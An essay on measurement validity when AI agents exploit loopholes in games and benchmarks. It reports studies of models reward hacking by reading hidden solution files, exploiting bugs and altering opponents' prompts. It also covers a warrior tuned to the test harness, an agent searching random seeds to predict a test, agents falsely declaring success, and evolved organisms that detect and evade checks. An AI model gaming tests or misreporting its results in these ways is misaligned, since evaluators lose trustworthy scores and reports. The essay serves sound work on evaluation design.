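The agents' own reports are a poor way to check whether they succeeded. In 39 sessions, agents declared success with designs that fell clearly short of the target. One agent expected its design to pass the 75% survival threshold, but it reached only 50.1%.

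### How often do models use a loophole?

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models use loopholes by planting them in 21 text-game environments and giving 12 models a simulated file system to explore. Software recorded each use of a loophole, so nobody had to judge it from a transcript. Each model played five series of three games in each environment, and a series counted as a hack if the model used a loophole even once. On average, models hacked 17.2% of their series, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

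| Planted loophole | Average across models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a bug in the game's own code | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Reading a hidden file with the solution | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| Changing what the opponent is told | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |

Roth and colleagues classify all four as reward hacking. The bug is the most debatable case, because a speedrunner would probably allow it in an any% run, whereas a model that opens the solution file no longer has to play. The overall average includes both kinds of case, so it overstates how often models went outside the game.

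Models exploited bugs almost three times as often as they read hidden solutions. They may have found the bugs more easily, because the buggy code was in an exposed file while the solution was hidden. The two loopholes also appeared in different sets of games, and each model's figure for bugs is based on only about 25 series. The difference therefore doesn't establish that models treat exploiting bugs as more acceptable than reading solutions.

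In further tests with five models, hacking generally increased as the games got harder. Telling the models to follow the rules reduced it, and explicitly forbidding hacks reduced it further, but neither stopped it. Threatening to replace a model that lost made little difference. In *Wordle*, three models kept their memory from one game to the next, and once they used the loophole, they almost always used it again.

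The effect of difficulty makes a plain win rate least reliable on the hardest levels, which are often the ones evaluators care about most. Roth and colleagues also report each model's win rate in games where it didn't hack, which averaged 52.1%. That figure can also be too high, because if a model turns to the loophole when a game is going badly, the remaining games are the ones it found easier.

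### Does the line depend on the interface?

One objection is that the line between a game and its surroundings depends on which interface the evaluator provided. In the *Minecraft* run, the agents played through Mineflayer, a programming library that let them identify blocks behind solid rock and read the dragon's internal state. This broke no rule, because Mineflayer was their normal view of the game. If another team had given its agents only a picture of the screen, and one agent had extracted the same information from the game's memory, that team would probably have disqualified the run.

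In *World of Warcraft*, GPT-6 Astra read the kind of messages that a server sends to any player's software, which turns them into pictures. It's hard to say why only the pictures should count as the real game.

The interface can also change the score a great deal even when nobody alleges cheating. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a standard harness, in which it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. In an earlier version of the *Pokémon Red* project whose harness lists legal options, Jev chose the buttons directly and never left the first town.

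The objection is right that evaluators choose where to draw the line, and an agent can hardly be blamed for using information that arrives with every reply. But a score isn't valid just because the interface allowed everything that produced it. *CausalGame*'s simulator gave agents the scenario's name, and the resulting scores were still misleading. Roth and colleagues supplied the tools for opening files, but a model that opens the solution to a *Wordle* puzzle hasn't shown that it can guess words.

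A better check is whether the agent still had to do what the evaluator set out to measure. Faldor and colleagues wanted to test long-term planning and teamwork, and the *Minecraft* agents still had to plan, build and fight for more than a day, even though they could see through rock. The *World of Warcraft* agent had to plan its quests, but it left navigation to a library and the server's own maps.

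## Does the answer depend on what the evaluation is for?

Suppose an agent plays an adventure game in which a locked gate blocks the way to a tower. The designers meant players to fetch a key from a cave, which takes a good player about 12 minutes. The agent pushes into a corner, slips through the wall and reaches the tower in 90 seconds. It uses only the controller, and nobody has banned glitches.

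On one view, whether this run is valid depends on what it is meant to show. It is excellent evidence that the wall has a hole in it, but it does little to show that the agent can plan.

### Validity belongs to the claim

This view comes from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 paper on language-model benchmarks, traces construct validity to psychologists who wanted to test for things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. An evaluator can't observe planning directly either, only button presses and a finishing time.

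Philosophers disagree about what it is that has validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe two accounts. On the correspondence account, validity is a property of the test, for instance that the ability really causes the score. On the argument-based account, it is a property of the interpretation somebody puts on the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt the argument-based account and write it, in slightly simplified form, as

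M ∧ A → I

Here M is the measurement, I is the inference somebody wants to draw from it, and A is the set of extra assumptions the inference needs. In the imagined run, M is "the agent reached the tower in 90 seconds". If I is "the agent plans well", A has to include something like "nobody gets there that fast without planning", which is false because an agent can go through the hole in the wall without planning. If I is "a player can reach the tower in 90 seconds", the inference needs almost no extra assumptions.

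Freiesleben and Zezulka developed this for benchmarks with fixed data sets, such as collections of images, but it carries over easily to games. They consider the two accounts complementary, and here both lead to the same practical advice. One implies that a game with an exploitable flaw is a bad test of planning, and the other that this run is poor evidence of planning. The argument-based account is more useful for exploits because it lets people use one recording for several claims. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* adds that ambitious claims need more support than modest ones, so a run that proves a modest claim may not be enough to support an ambitious one.

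### Finding bugs

For somebody looking for bugs, clipping through a wall is a success. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) describe trying out this kind of bug-finding at the game company Electronic Arts in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They built small test areas and deliberately left the collision surface off a wall in one of them so that characters could walk through it.

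They then compared a scripted agent with a learning agent. The scripted agent followed a navigation mesh, a map of walkable ground used to work out the shortest path. The learning agent could move in the same ways as a player with a gamepad, and sensed its surroundings with 12 beams. It earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost the same amount for moving away. The scripted agent never used the gap, but the learning agent learned to walk straight through the wall. It needed about 88 million frames of training to reach 80% of the maximum reward.

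Bergdahl and colleagues think their learning agent had an advantage over human testers in finding exploits because it didn't know roughly how the game was supposed to work. In another test area, they placed five spots where a character gets stuck, and found all five by looking at where agents ran out of time. Together, the agents took about 30,000 actions a second, which they equate to 3,000 human players.

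Finding a hole that the researchers made in a small area is easier than finding an unknown one in a full-size game. The agent's score also matters little in testing. Early in training the agents wandered across the map, but by the end they kept to a near-optimal path through the wall. A fully trained agent might therefore be a worse tester than a half-trained one, because it would probably miss a second hole.

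Researchers sometimes find bugs without looking for them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories about algorithms that imitate evolution, including one from 1997 by Robert Feldt. He tried to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost at once got suspiciously good results. The software had evolved to apply a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which meant no strain on the aircraft or the pilot and so a perfect score. It would have been disastrous as a braking system, but the episode helped inspire early work on using evolution to test software.

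### Measuring the best reachable score

An evaluator may only want to know how fast anyone can finish the game. A single 90-second run proves that 90 seconds is possible, as long as others can replay it on the same version of the game. It doesn't matter whether the agent was clever or lucky, or how many attempts it took. Makers of tool-assisted speedruns work on the same basis.

The best score from many games shows only that the score is reachable. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, cite a case from the benchmark EdgeBench in which an agent got around the fixed random seed in *NetHack* and collected lucky games over 311 tries. If a certain high score comes up in 1% of games, the chance of seeing it at least once in 311 games is 1 − 0.99³¹¹, or about 96%. An agent that played only once would miss it 99% of the time.

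A contest result can be accurate and still be weak evidence of how well the winner plays. Lehman and colleagues describe a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe contest, played on an unlimited board, in a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin. One program, trained by evolution, won many games by placing a mark extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The move was available to every player, so the wins are a fair record of the contest, but they are almost no evidence that the program was good at getting five in a row.

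### Measuring learning or planning

Someone who wants to measure planning should give the 90-second run little weight, because the agent skipped the part of the game that required a plan. More generally, Shao and colleagues hold that a score supports a claim about an ability only if success in the test requires that ability. They look for runs in which the test offers a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the score overstates the ability as a result. They don't ask whether the agent broke a rule, since ordinary actions can also spoil a measurement.

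One example comes from *Core War*, a game in which two programs, called warriors, share a simulated computer's memory and try to disable each other. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, agents had to write a single strong warrior. The warrior always played 100 rounds in a row against the same opponent and could keep some memory from one round to the next.

Claude Opus 4.8 noticed this and tuned its warrior to the exact test command. The warrior alternated between two ready-made strategies in the early rounds, recorded which one won more often, and played that one for the remaining rounds.

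Shao and colleagues call the score misleading because the warrior would not do well against a different opponent or in a test without memory. They are probably right about memory, since without it the warrior can't learn which strategy works. Their claim about opponents is less convincing, because trying two strategies and keeping the better one is a sensible way to play an unfamiliar opponent if there are enough rounds. They also don't report a rerun against new opponents. An evaluator interested in adapting over a long match might consider this warrior a good answer. Shao and colleagues' remedy of randomly varying the opponents and clearing the memory between rounds makes sense for an evaluator who wants one robust strategy.

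When a comparison is available, they measure how much a shortcut inflated the score:

G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

G is S(exploit), the score with the shortcut, minus S(intended), the score on the same task without it. If an agent finishes nine of ten levels when the walls have holes and three of ten after someone repairs them, G is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Shao and colleagues found gaps between 0.447 and 1.00 in five cases from various benchmarks, not including the *Core War* task. All five had a known problem, so they don't show how large the gap usually is.

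Clipping through the wall may still be evidence of exploration if the agent worked out where the gap was, but we can't tell from the finishing time whether it did.

People who say that games measure general abilities can also check whether game scores agree with other tests. *AI GameStore* (2026) makes this comparison for seven models, using a benchmark built from human games. Its overall ranking correlated at 0.94 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. For single abilities, the correlations with related tests ranged from 0.90 for physical reasoning to 0.70 for memory and 0.66 for learning how a game's world works. With only seven models, the two lowest figures could be due to chance. Such agreement also can't show that an individual run was free of exploits, because if stronger models are also better at finding glitches such as holes in walls, the rankings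 will agree whether or not the models used them.

### Predicting behaviour outside the game

Evaluators sometimes use an agent's behavior in a game to predict what it will do elsewhere. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) tested such a prediction by training an agent in a copy of a game and then moving it to the original.

The game was a scene from the shooter *Doom*, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player has to survive for up to 2,100 steps, about a minute. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train neural networks to predict what would happen next, including whether the player would die. These networks served as a copy of the game, and a very small controller learned to play entirely inside it.

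In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in a network's copy of the game from firing. It could also move in a way that put out fireballs as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could see the internal state of the network that ran the copy, which they compare to letting a player read the game engine's memory.

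Adding randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, made the copy harder to exploit. The table shows the average number of steps survived.

| Temperature | In the copy | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two agents that looked nearly perfect in the copy did no better in the real game than pressing buttons at random, which lasted an average of 210 steps. At the lowest temperature, the agent didn't need an exploit, because the monsters in the copy never fired whatever it did. The agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 scored much lower in the copy but did best in the real game, beating the previous leaderboard best of 820.

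Simulated bodies raise the same problem for predictions about the physical world. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures built from blocks. Lehman and colleagues report that some of his swimmers reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly. Sims's simulator used Euler's method, which moves everything forward in small time steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step.

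A weight on a spring shows why twitching worked. If h is the length of a time step and ω is how fast the weight vibrates, Euler's method multiplies the spring's energy by 1 + (hω)² at every step, although the true energy stays the same. With hω = 0.01, the energy grows by about 1% over 100 steps. If the weight vibrates ten times as fast, the energy grows by about 170%. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but they benefited from the same kind of error. Other creatures jumped like grasshoppers by knocking two of their own corners together, which set off a bug in the collision code. Neither trick would help a real robot, because both depend on errors in the simulator.

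However, some behaviour that researchers don't want would also work outside the simulator. When Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, they grew tall and fell over instead of learning to walk. The physics was sound, since a tall object can fall over in the real world too. An exploit carries over if whatever it relies on also exists outside the simulator.

Even a solution that works in the physical world may depend on the conditions it was tested in. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which researchers evolved a real electronic circuit to produce a steady signal. The circuit instead amplified radio waves it picked up from nearby computers. It worked in that laboratory, but would presumably have stopped working if someone had turned off the computers.

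CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, applies a similar standard to information. It objects when an agent repairs an old software bug by looking up how programmers later fixed it, because nobody can look up the fix for a new bug. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server through one particular vulnerability, but instead flooded it with random data until it stopped responding. CAISI lists this as an unintended solution, which is right if the test is meant to measure whether the model can exploit that vulnerability. But flooding can work on real servers too, so the run may still be some evidence of whether the model could take one offline.

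The imagined wall clip is nearly useless for predicting how a robot would navigate a warehouse with solid walls. It is slightly better evidence that the agent will use whatever loopholes it finds. Even then, a run in which nobody had banned glitches is little evidence of how the agent would behave under a ban.

### Does the result survive a change?

An evaluator who isn't sure what a result depends on can change something and run the test again.

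| Change | If the agent still succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the wall | It can use another route | It probably depended on the hole |
| Use another emulator or a console | The glitch probably belongs to the game | The glitch may belong to the emulator |
| Try a new level without the hole | Some of its skill carries over | It may have learned one map |
| Try a new level with a similar hole | It may know a general trick | It may have memorised one spot |

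The purpose of the evaluation determines which of these tests matter. Someone looking for bugs wants to confirm that the trick stops working after the repair. Someone keeping records cares mostly about the emulator. Someone measuring planning cares about how the agent performs once the wall is repaired and on a new level without a hole.

It also matters whether the agent is trained again after the change. Once Sims fixed his simulator, evolution produced other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. This shows that his method could find proper solutions, but not that the twitching swimmers could already swim properly. Similarly, an agent that gets stuck at a repaired wall may never have practised the route through the cave, and might learn it quickly with more training.

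Learning systems can also adapt to the checks. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random mix as the normal ones. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped them up only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking how fast each family line copied itself in the normal environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors. An evaluator who keeps training an agent against the same patched level should expect the agent to adapt to the patches in a similar way.

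Shao and colleagues' categories help to judge whether an agent went looking for a trick or stumbled on it. They distinguish between an agent that made no use of a shortcut, one that came across it without seeking it, one that used it deliberately, and one that built a method around it. In one of their cases, an agent searched about 200,000 random seeds until it could predict a supposedly random test. In the adventure game, an agent that slides through the wall while turning round has stumbled on the gap, while one that writes a program to push against every wall in the level has gone looking for it.

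Starting the agent 50 times from slightly different positions helps show whether it learned the trick or got lucky. If it heads for the corner 45 times, it has learned the trick, but if it slips through the hole only once, it was probably lucky. This test only helps with claims about discovery, because the 90-second time is equally poor evidence of planning whether the agent found the hole on purpose or by accident.

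### Can people choose the purpose afterwards?

If validity depends on purpose, people can pick a purpose after seeing the result. When an agent clips through a wall, its laboratory can say the test was meant to measure the best reachable time, while a rival can say it was meant to measure planning. Both claims would technically satisfy the argument-based account.

The usual reply is that evaluators should commit to a purpose in advance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in testing language models, recommends that researchers state how they will interpret a score, how they will run the test and what decision the score will inform, before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in ability. The survey also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, many of which used unclear or disputed definitions of what they were measuring. A vague definition makes it easier to change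 an evaluation's purpose later.

For the adventure game, evaluators could state their commitment in one sentence: "We are measuring planning, so a run that passes through a solid wall doesn't count towards the main score." They can't list every glitch beforehand, but they can say how they will judge new ones, for example by asking two people who don't know which agent produced the run.

Researchers can reasonably change what they claim an evaluation shows after seeing the results. Feldt set out to land aircraft and ended up with a way to find software bugs, which was fine because he didn't claim that the brakes worked. Under Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure, researchers should also narrow a claim when the evidence turns out weaker than they had hoped. The change becomes misleading when they keep the original headline, so that "our agent finished the game in 90 seconds" still sounds like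 praise for the agent's planning.

Readers may use an evaluation for a different purpose than the one its evaluators declared. If an agent exploits a glitch to pass through a wall, a games company and a robotics company could reasonably disagree about whether the solution is valid. To judge for themselves, they need the evaluators to publish the recording and the version of the game along with the score.
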